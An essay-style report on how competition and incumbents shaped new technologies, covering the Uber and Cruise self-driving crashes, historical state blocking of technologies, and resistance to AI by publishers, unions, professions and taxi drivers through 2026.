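Carmakers worried that people who could easily order a ride would stop buying cars. In January 2016 General Motors (GM) invested $500 million in Lyft. In March it agreed to buy Cruise, a self-driving start-up with about 40 employees, for a price that the press put at up to $1 billion and GM's accounts at $581 million. (Barrios and his colleagues found that new car registrations actually rose after ride-hailing arrived, so the worry was at least premature.)

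Uber was just as worried. The driver's pay is a large part of a fare, so a company with driverless cars might undercut everyone else. Google had been working on driverless cars since 2009. In 2015 Uber hired dozens of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in August 2016 Kalanick told Business Insider that Uber would be finished if another company developed driverless cars first and offered cheaper rides. Six years after its first trip, Uber was in much the same position as Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, because it had an established business that a rival with new technology could take.

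Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh that September, with employees at the wheel. In December it started in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, published its findings in November 2019.

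The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to stop the car braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that the manufacturer, Volvo, had built into the car.

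Uber relied on the employee in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of test drivers, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice if the driver wasn't watching the road.

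This deployment was unsafe. The danger of inattention was already well known. In 2013, Google had tested a system that needed human supervision, and it gave up on the system after finding employees sleeping or putting on make-up at the wheel. Uber was also capable of building better software. In a simulation of the crash, a later version began to brake more than four seconds before impact.

It is harder to show that competition was responsible. The Board didn't list it as a cause. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber wanted to start a driverless service by the end of 2018, although its cars were struggling to travel 13 miles without a driver stepping in. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, had warned senior colleagues by email that the cars were having accidents too often and that test drivers weren't properly trained. The deadline probably made Uber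 less willing to stop and fix these problems. But poor management could have produced the same failures even if Uber had had no rivals, and competition doesn't explain why nobody checked what the drivers were doing.

Uber stopped its road tests of self-driving cars for nine months and resumed them with two employees in each car. In December 2020, it announced a deal to hand its self-driving division over to Aurora, another self-driving company.

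### The Cruise crash and a slower competitor

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo, as Google's project was now called, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars were obstructing her crews. A week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the state told the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and left her seriously injured. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, said an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

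Cruise made things worse by failing to tell officials clearly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later the company stopped driverless trips nationwide. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also investigated for Cruise, blamed the unclear disclosure on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It didn't find that staff had set out to deceive officials, but in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

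The investigators didn't blame competition for this crash either. Former and current employees told the New York Times that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed before safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. This might explain why Cruise was expanding to new cities while its cars were still obstructing fire engines. It explains the dragging less convincingly, because a more patient company might also have failed to foresee such a rare sequence of events.

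GM's ownership didn't make Cruise noticeably careful, although GM had a reputation to protect and a century of experience with car safety. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and cited growing competition as one reason.

Waymo was in the same race and took longer over each step. It opened a driverless service to the general public only in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, after more than a decade of work. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. These are the company's own figures, and Cruise had also published a favourable comparison with human drivers in 2023. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Taxi and delivery drivers'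 unions are now fighting its permits in cities such as Boston.

Waymo's record suggests that a company can compete in the race to develop robotaxis without cutting back its safety checks as far as Uber did. But Waymo could more easily be patient, because its parent company, Alphabet, earned its money from advertising and stood to lose little if robotaxis arrived a few years later. Uber believed its whole business depended on developing them in time.

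## When have states blocked new technologies, and when have they hurried them?

American politicians let Uber in partly because they were afraid of losing votes. Some unelected rulers have blocked new technologies because they too were afraid of losing power. Emperor Francis I of Austria rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", as Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) recount in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. States have often hurried new technologies when they feared a foreign enemy more than their own subjects.

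### The political replacement effect

In Frieden and Silve's model, an elite blocks an innovation that would cost it more income than it could recover in tax. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the main obstacle is the risk of losing power, rather than income. A ruler who is sure of staying in power can let the country get richer and then tax it. Britain's landowners accepted industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land. But a ruler who loses power can't count on anyone to compensate him. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect, by analogy with Arrow's replacement effect.

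A new technology can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, such as factory owners, who can then spend more on a struggle for power. It can also cause unrest. A king can station troops in provinces he knows are rebellious, but he can't tell which ones a new industry will upset. Blocking the technology is risky too, since people may replace him with someone who will allow it.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 in tax and a new technology would raise this to 125. The table applies the model to three rulers who differ only in how hard they are to remove. Expected income is the ruler's income multiplied by his chance of keeping power.

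| Ruler's position | Chance of survival if he allows it | Expected income | Chance of survival if he blocks it | Expected income | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 50% | 62.5 | 25% | 25 | Allows |
| In between | 70% | 87.5 | 100% | 100 | Blocks |
| Secure | 100% | 125 | 100% | 100 | Allows |

Rulers are most likely to block a new technology when they face some competition for power but are safe as long as nothing changes. Rulers in open competition need to adopt the technology to stay popular, and secure rulers have nothing to fear from it. Rulers are also more likely to block a technology if power brings them income that the technology wouldn't increase, such as dues from serfs. They are less likely to block it if their workers are educated, because industry will then produce more to tax.

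Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European countries industrialised before others. They regard the British aristocracy as secure, because the House of Lords protected it until the early twentieth century. Prussia's landowning nobles, the Junkers, opposed industry in the east of the country until about 1850, partly because they feared socialism. They stopped resisting once they had formed an alliance with industrialists that kept them in power. The rulers of Russia and Austria controlled their countries but feared revolution.

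Acemoglu and Robinson admit that these readings are speculative. Nobody measured how secure each ruler was at the time, and the model predicts that both very secure and very insecure rulers adopt new technology, so it is easy to classify the ruler of any country that industrialised as one or the other. Their evidence about motives is stronger. Austrian officials opposed large factories because they expected factory workers to spread revolutionary ideas. The Russian state had similar worries about railways, though Tsar Nicholas I built a line from St Petersburg to Moscow that opened in 1851.

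### Threats from abroad

Now suppose that the ruler in between has a hostile neighbour. If he blocks the technology, there is a 20% chance that the neighbour will invade and depose him, but there is no risk of this if he allows it. His expected income from blocking falls from 100 to 80, which is less than the 87.5 he expects from allowing the technology, so he now allows it.

Russia also changed its policy after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Japan began to industrialise after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Its new rulers made the change less dangerous for themselves by removing the powers of the great lords and leaving much of industry to a few families close to the government. But Austria changed its policy after a revolution at home in 1848, so a foreign threat isn't always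 necessary for a state to change course.

In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor (2017) argues that governments overrule the losers from new technologies when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home. He calls this "creative insecurity". The threat can be economic. For example, a country that imports most of its food and fuel needs exports to pay for them. Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all became much more innovative after 1970, and most of them had dangerous neighbours. Taylor also lists twenty long-standing democracies that never became leading innovators, so democracy alone doesn't make a country a leading innovator.

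However, some of Taylor's signs of low domestic tension, such as few strikes and low inequality, could result from successful innovation. He also measures innovation by patents, which record inventions, not how widely people use them. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, study adoption directly, using data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They find that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and that governments' policies to promote technology were related to worries about foreign competition. This supports Taylor's general idea, although it explains why adoption sped up in certain periods, not why one country was faster than another.

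A government in a hurry may also take less care. Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. In the mid-1950s it also wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban tests. Lorna Arnold's history *Windscale 1957* (1992) describes overworked staff who had to make new bomb materials in reactors not designed for the purpose. In October 1957 one reactor caught fire and released radioactive iodine, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The fire also happened partly because engineers poorly understood how the reactor's graphite core stored energy, which military deadlines had left them little time to study.

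### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

One of the best-known stories of a state blocking a technology is probably wrong. In it, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, and Selim I made it punishable by death in 1515. *Why Nations Fail*, a 2012 book by Acemoglu and Robinson, repeats the story. So does Calestous Juma, a scholar of technology policy, in a BusinessDay article, though he says only that Selim "is said to have" issued the decree.

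Schwartz (2017) concludes in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* that the available sources don't support the claim that the sultans banned printing (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). She traces the claim to early modern Europe. Ottomans picked it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians treated it as established. She also criticises historians for continuing to assume that printing would have revolutionised Ottoman society.

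Ottoman rulers tolerated some presses, since Jews in Istanbul were printing Hebrew books by the end of the fifteenth century. The first Turkish-Muslim press opened in 1727, with the support of Sultan Ahmed III. In *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, Titleman lists historians' explanations for the late start, including sultans' decrees, opposition from scribes, too few buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. Some have also blamed religion, but *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital* reports that the historian Christoph Neumann rejects the idea that Islam and printing were incompatible. The new press published only 17 titles before it fell idle in the 1740s. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, we would expect many more books once printing was legal.

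There is better evidence for a narrower restriction, since the 1727 permission to print covered secular books but not religious ones. Juma argues that the sultans wanted to keep control of religious knowledge because their authority depended on it, and that they had seen printing weaken the pope's authority during the Reformation. This would fit the political replacement effect. Protecting jobs probably wasn't the main motive, because the sultans allowed secular printing even though calligraphers protested by marching through Istanbul with their pens and inkstands in coffins.

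### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is supposed to have given up guns. Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600, and its government later restricted who could make and buy guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presented this as evidence that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

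Later research shows that Japan restricted guns but never gave them up. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (David Howell, 2009) describes how samurai armies kept their guns and villagers used many to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. In the 1680s the government ordered a national survey of guns in the countryside, which suggests that they were not rare there.

Japanese guns stopped improving under the Tokugawa government. In the early 1850s most soldiers still had matchlocks, which are fired with a burning cord, much like those of 1600. The government had reason to discourage better guns, because its most likely enemies were Japanese lords. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret its severe limits on foreign trade similarly, as an attempt to preserve the regime. But Japan was at peace for most of two centuries, so there was little demand for better guns. After the American fleet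 arrived, both the government and the lords hurried to buy modern weapons.

### Troops and the law against British machine-breakers

The British state defended new machines against people who lost their living to them. In 1769 Parliament made destroying a mill punishable by death. In 1779, after crowds wrecked cotton machinery in Lancashire, magistrates at Preston resolved that destroying machines there would only drive machinery elsewhere and harm British trade. In 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen industry.

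The Luddites began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the movement soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Parliament extended the death penalty to frame-breaking in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

The Luddites in Nottinghamshire mainly attacked employers who cut pay or used knitting frames to make shoddy stockings. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters there had worked with frames for generations, so the common description of the Luddites as enemies of technology is misleading. The government was at war with France and feared an uprising, so in opposing the Luddites it was defending property and order at least as much as new technology.

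Punishing people who broke machines didn't always bring the machines back into use. In 1830, farm workers in southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The courts sent nearly 500 of the workers to Australia, but many farmers went without the machines for years afterwards. Some magistrates had advised farmers to give them up.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1996) sees such conflicts as partly about who should decide: the market, a parliament, a court, a mob or the voters. In a market, people have influence in proportion to what they spend, so a technology can spread even if it leaves most people worse off. The losers then try to move the decision elsewhere. Few machine-breakers could vote, which made it easier for Parliament to leave the decision to the market. Mokyr suggests that democracy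 might sometimes slow innovation because the losers can vote, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson expect open political competition to encourage it.

### Adopting a weapon and spreading a technology

A government can want a new technology and still fail to adopt it. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. A high price mainly excludes poor countries, but the need to reorganise can stop rich ones too, especially if their forces have long-established habits and rarely experiment.

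Aircraft carriers were extremely expensive and required navies to reorganise. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were ahead because they had done more to build their tactics around aircraft. Very few other countries copied them. Nuclear weapons were also extremely expensive but required less reorganisation, so a rich state could fit them into its existing forces more easily. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA largely kept to the methods they knew, while younger groups adopted it.

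Horowitz's theory suggests that one state's early adoption of a weapon won't always start a race to adopt it. A country that can't afford aircraft carriers can buy submarines to sink them, or find an ally that has carriers. A government may also respond slowly because it can't change its own organisation, which can happen in a ministry that buys AI software as well as in a navy.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) questions whether states gain much from being first. Ding argues that the biggest economic gains come from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and take decades to arrive. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools through American industry and to the many ordinary engineers who could use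 them. A century later Japan led in several branches of electronics, but American companies made wider use of computers.

If he is right, a government that wants long-term power should worry less about a rival's latest breakthrough and more about training engineers. This is less true of weapons, where a lead of a few months could matter. Ministers who believe that being first decides everything will still hurry new technologies.

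### How often does blocking work?

Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, estimate how much established producers slow new technologies, using data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. They infer the effect of lobbying indirectly because nobody has good records of it over two centuries.

They reason that lobbying should matter most when the old technology is nearly as good as the new one. The telegraph carried a page from Chicago to New York in five minutes, while the post took ten days, so protecting the post would have been hopeless. The telephone was at most about three times as fast as the telegraph for comparable tasks, so telegraph companies had a better chance. If lobbying matters, political institutions that make it easy should slow the spread of telephones more than that of telegraphs. Other differences between countries, such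 as wealth, should affect both.

In the data, military governments slowed technologies with a close competitor more than others, while democracy and effective courts helped such technologies more than others. Countries with independent legislatures were also slower to adopt them, perhaps because such legislatures can sell protection without anyone overruling them. Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in the spread of these technologies.

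That estimate depends on which technologies they judged to be close competitors, and some of the results weaken when they allow for fixed differences between countries. The case of telephones in Japan is also less clear than they suggest. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s, but it fell behind under military rule and didn't catch up again until 1960. They blame established producers, who persuaded the government to keep out foreign investors. But Japan also fought and lost a long war, which would have held back telephones under any government.

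Even successful lobbying mostly just delayed new technologies. All 20 technologies eventually spread, and the model assumes that political barriers don't last forever. In Juma's examples, too, resistance either failed or caused long delays. Charles II of England ordered coffeehouses closed in 1675 but backed down within two weeks. American horse traders handed out leaflets praising the mule in the early twentieth century, but their campaign didn't stop tractors. Dairy farmers did much better against margarine. Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950, and Wisconsin banned yellow margarine until 1967.

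A state or region can also keep blocking a technology while it spreads elsewhere. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987 but kept importing electricity from France, which generates most of its power in reactors. The EU grows very few GM crops but imports a lot of GM soya for animal feed. A local ban can protect people from a local danger, such as a reactor accident, but gives much less protection against a danger that crosses borders.

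Lasting worldwide abandonment is rarer. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in 2023, lists technologies that people didn't pursue despite apparently large incentives. It includes three cases its compilers have investigated and eleven they consider plausible but haven't investigated. The investigated cases are geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

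Neither geoengineering, nuclear power nor human challenge trials have clearly been abandoned for good. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth at least $1 trillion a year by mid-century. So far its opponents have mainly prevented experiments, and a future government could still go ahead with it. Countries that reject nuclear power can reverse that decision. British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with Covid-19 in 2021, though too late to speed up the first vaccines.

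Two of the cases that AI Impacts hasn't investigated look more lasting. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later phased out nearly all production. The United States stopped using nuclear explosions for construction and mining in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union stopped in 1988. Both technologies had substitutes, since chemical companies could sell other coolants and engineers could use ordinary explosives. A technology with large benefits and no good substitute would probably be harder to give up.

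### The cases that nobody recorded

We can't use these examples to estimate how often blocking works, because nobody chose them at random. Suppose governments oppose 100 new technologies and 40 of them disappear. A historian who starts with the technologies we use today will find only the 60 that survived, and may conclude that blocking never works. Comin and Hobijn's data have this problem, because they cover only major technologies that spread. The AI Impacts list has the opposite problem, because its compilers looked for technologies that people had held back from.

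Some successful blocking also leaves hardly any trace. If a ministry lets investors know that it will never grant a permit, nobody builds a factory and historians have no ban to find. Quiet adoption is just as easy to miss. As Mokyr points out, there was little public outcry when carmakers switched to fuel injection, so histories of resistance leave such cases out.

A fairer test would start with all the technologies that inventors or companies proposed in a particular period, including the ones now forgotten, and record what each government did and what happened next. It would also need to separate technologies that governments stopped from those that simply weren't good enough. Airships are on the AI Impacts list, for example, but aeroplanes might have replaced them even if nobody had opposed airships.

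## Which established industries and professions have resisted AI, and what did they gain?

Publishers, unions, therapists and taxi drivers have tried to restrict AI since 2023. None of them could keep AI itself off the market, but each had some control over something AI companies or their customers wanted, such as books, actors' faces, professional licences or access to city streets. Most got money, job guarantees or a delay.

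### Copyright holders

News, book, music and film companies demanded payment for the works that AI developers had copied to train their models. Many sued, and some also sold licences. American law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use", which depends largely on whether the use transforms the original work and whether it damages the market for that work.

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could train its Claude models on books without permission, but that it had broken the law by keeping more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over the piracy, which could have brought damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal provides about $3,000 per book for nearly 500,000 books, before legal fees and other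 costs (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). About 350 authors opted out, and some hope to win more in their own lawsuits (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026).

The settlement did little to establish that AI companies must pay for training. Alsup also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, so a developer that follows his ruling can train on a book for little more than the price of one copy. Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion payment, which equals about eight days of its revenue at the rate Pejic gives for the third quarter of 2026.

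Other judges have given copyright holders more hope. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool, and Ross appealed. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta against another group of authors, but only because the authors had shown too little harm to their sales. He suggested that authors could often win by showing that AI-written books would flood the market, an argument known as market dilution.

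The New York Times' 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft may test that argument. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Internal documents from the case suggest that chatbots take publishers' readers. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, who wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive". Microsoft found that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine.

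In September 2026, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. It argued that the public benefits of AI training far outweigh any harm to competitors, and that the Times' reading of the law would create a barrier to entry. It said payments for training material would mostly be "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", according to The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*. The Times replied that AI companies need to pay fairly for what they use.

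Meanwhile, publishers have been selling licences to AI developers. David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers that want to license their work, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had signed such deals. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The Times itself licensed articles to Amazon in 2025. A licence can also help a publisher in court against developers that haven't paid, because it is evidence that the work has a market price.

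In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make clips with its characters, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI decided to close Sora the following March, and the deal fell through. In music, Universal settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio, and Warner settled its lawsuits against Udio and another generator, Suno. Both labels also agreed to license recordings. But music publishers are still suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs.

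### Writers, actors and dockworkers

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' new contract let studios use AI but removed much of the saving from doing so. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft to improve, the studio must say so and pay for an original script, which costs more than a rewrite. It can't require the writer to use AI. Under the actors' contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica. If the studio uses the replica in place of the actor in the same production, it must pay for the days the actor would have worked. Both contracts ran until mid-2026, so the unions had to bargain for these terms again.

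The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, wanted a complete ban on port automation. Much of this technology is older than modern AI, but it raises the same question about jobs. The union struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract raises wages by 62% and keeps the previous contract's ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce machines that need some human control, but they must guarantee jobs alongside them. The dockworkers had more bargaining power than the writers because a port strike interrupts other companies' trade within days.

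### Therapists, doctors and lawyers

Licensed professions already had laws against unlicensed competitors, and some have extended these laws to AI. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Because the law is aimed at services sold as therapy, it protects therapists from start-ups that advertise a cheaper substitute, but not from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use instead.

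The California Medical Association sponsored a law that has been in force since 2025. Under the law, health insurers may use AI to review claims, but only a qualified clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The law preserves some work for doctors, although its main effect is to stop insurers from refusing care automatically.

Lawyers have resisted AI mostly by relying on existing rules. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its chief executive dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he could be prosecuted. The bar had an obvious interest in stopping the company, but DoNotPay's product was also doubtful. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 for claiming, without testing, that its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one.

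### Drivers against robotaxis

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers want to keep driverless cars off the streets, or at least to keep a paid person in each one. They have mostly succeeded where the law already required a driver, because they only had to stop the law from changing.

New York law requires a licensed driver with at least one hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxi companies operate in the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance had argued that job losses upstate would spread to the city, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, also opposed the plan. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) calls the withdrawal welcome news for Uber, whose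 own entry taxi owners had fought a decade earlier. Uber's interests are mixed, however, because it offers Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

In 2025, Boston councillors proposed banning driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs. Even after the study, each car would have needed a human operator, according to Claims Journal (2025). The Teamsters and the App Drivers Union, which represents over 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, campaigned for restrictions. In spring 2026, the governor's office dropped a measure to legalise robotaxis statewide. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, attributes the decision to a meeting with the unions.

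A bill in Washington, D.C., offered drivers much more, but it failed in a council committee in November 2026 on a 3–3 vote. It would have allowed robotaxis by 2028, capped them at 800, and given Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively. According to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, the bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, wanted to avoid repeating the city's mistake of letting Uber and Lyft start without rules.

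Minneapolis had no such protection in place when its council voted 7–6 in October 2026 to require a paid human monitor in every driverless taxi. Waymo called the requirement "a de-facto ban". The mayor vetoed it and the council couldn't override him, according to Mass Transit's *MN: St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo*.

In California, state agencies decide who may run a robotaxi service, so local opponents have little power. Waymo opened in San Diego in September 2026 despite a formal protest from the city's transit authority. Afterwards, San Diego's city council could only pass a resolution asking for more local control and a ban at the airport (KPBS, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). The Teamsters also supported bills to require a person in every heavy driverless truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024,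 although state rules at the time already kept driverless trucks of that size off public roads.

Unions did better in California when they joined a campaign about emergency response. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency told developers that driverless cars were repeatedly interfering with police and other emergency crews. On 30 September Governor Newsom signed a law that unions, emergency services and local governments had supported. From July 2028 it will set standards for remote drivers, let officials penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews, and require companies to have technicians who can go to an incident, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law doesn't require a driver in the car.

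### Delay or a price

Drivers have delayed robotaxis in some of the most valuable American markets but have not slowed their spread elsewhere. By June 2026, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*), and it has since expanded to about 15. Dockworkers have blocked fully automated equipment at their ports until 2030. Illinois has stopped one kind of service, but people can partly replace it with an ordinary chatbot.

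Copyright holders, writers and actors have mostly made AI more expensive to build or use. This need not slow deployment, and Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout the lawsuit against it. Higher costs may also favour the richest developers. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business, whereas a start-up with the same liability would probably have closed. The Justice Department's warning about a barrier to entry therefore has some merit, although small developers would suffer less if courts set a modest fee per work.

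These established interests are a partial counterexample to the claim that incumbents speed up a race, because they slow AI where they can. Drivers are the clearest case. But these groups mostly control particular uses of AI and have had little influence over when developers release new models.

### Safety or income

Copyright suits and the Hollywood contracts are about income and control, though the contracts' consent rules also protect actors from misuse of their likenesses. Robotaxi rules and professional licensing are harder to classify, because supporters say these restrictions protect the public as well as their own jobs. A useful test is whether evidence of safety would be enough to lift the restriction.

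California's freeway ban passes that test. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and similar incidents had occurred in May. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Boston's draft fails the test because it would have kept a human operator in each car whatever the study found.

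The strongest argument that rules protecting established workers also protect the public is that these workers notice dangers that a company's statistics miss. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones, so these incidents would barely affect its crash record, but construction workers were still at risk. Drivers had a financial reason to publicise robotaxis that blocked ambulances, and federal regulators found the problem was real. A human monitor might have prevented some of these incidents, although the one in Uber's Tempe crash was watching television.

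Keeping robotaxis out probably leaves more people injured, which is the best argument against doing so. In July 2026, a research team at Hunter College in New York reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The revised version found 62% fewer crashes with injuries and 87% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The correction is more persuasive than Waymo's own figures because the team's leader, Sam Schwartz, is a prominent sceptic of driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers (Ibrahim, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*).

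If for-hire vehicles have 100 injury crashes over some distance, a 62% reduction would mean 38. The benefit in New York could be smaller, since Waymo's safety record comes from other cities, and cheap robotaxis might add traffic or draw people away from buses and trains. Even so, safety alone is a weak reason for a complete ban. Zachary Parker, one of the D.C. councillors who voted against the bill, said he supported driverless cars in principle, but his concerns included their effect on existing jobs. Protecting drivers' incomes is a legitimate aim, but a city could also do it by taxing robotaxi rides and compensating drivers.

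The evidence on AI therapy is thinner. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that a specially built chatbot reduced symptoms of depression by about half on average, considerably more than in people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could intervene, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised product would be safe. It does suggest that Illinois could have required testing and supervision instead of banning AI therapy.

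## How have large technology companies tried to absorb AI start-ups and shape the rules?

Unlike taxi drivers and publishers, who could delay AI or charge for it, the largest technology companies could buy into it. They have financed the leading AI start-ups, hired whole teams from smaller ones and bought others outright. They didn't keep control of OpenAI or Anthropic, but they make a lot of money from both. AI companies have backed some state safety laws and fought others, often opposing one another.

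### How co-option is supposed to work

Lemley and Wansley ask why no newcomer has displaced the five technology giants in the past twenty years. They think the giants' executives have read Christensen and don't want to end up like IBM, so they use investments, access to data, regulation and acquisitions to co-opt start-ups that might threaten them.

Large technology companies learn about start-ups partly by investing in them. Alphabet's main venture fund manages more than $8 billion. Start-ups seeking money have to explain their technology and plans to investors, who don't usually sign confidentiality agreements first. A large company that invests may also get a seat on the start-up's board, where it can steer the start-up away from competing with it. Independent investors have reason to help these large companies, because they earn most of their profits from selling a few start-ups at very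 high prices, which only a few companies can pay.

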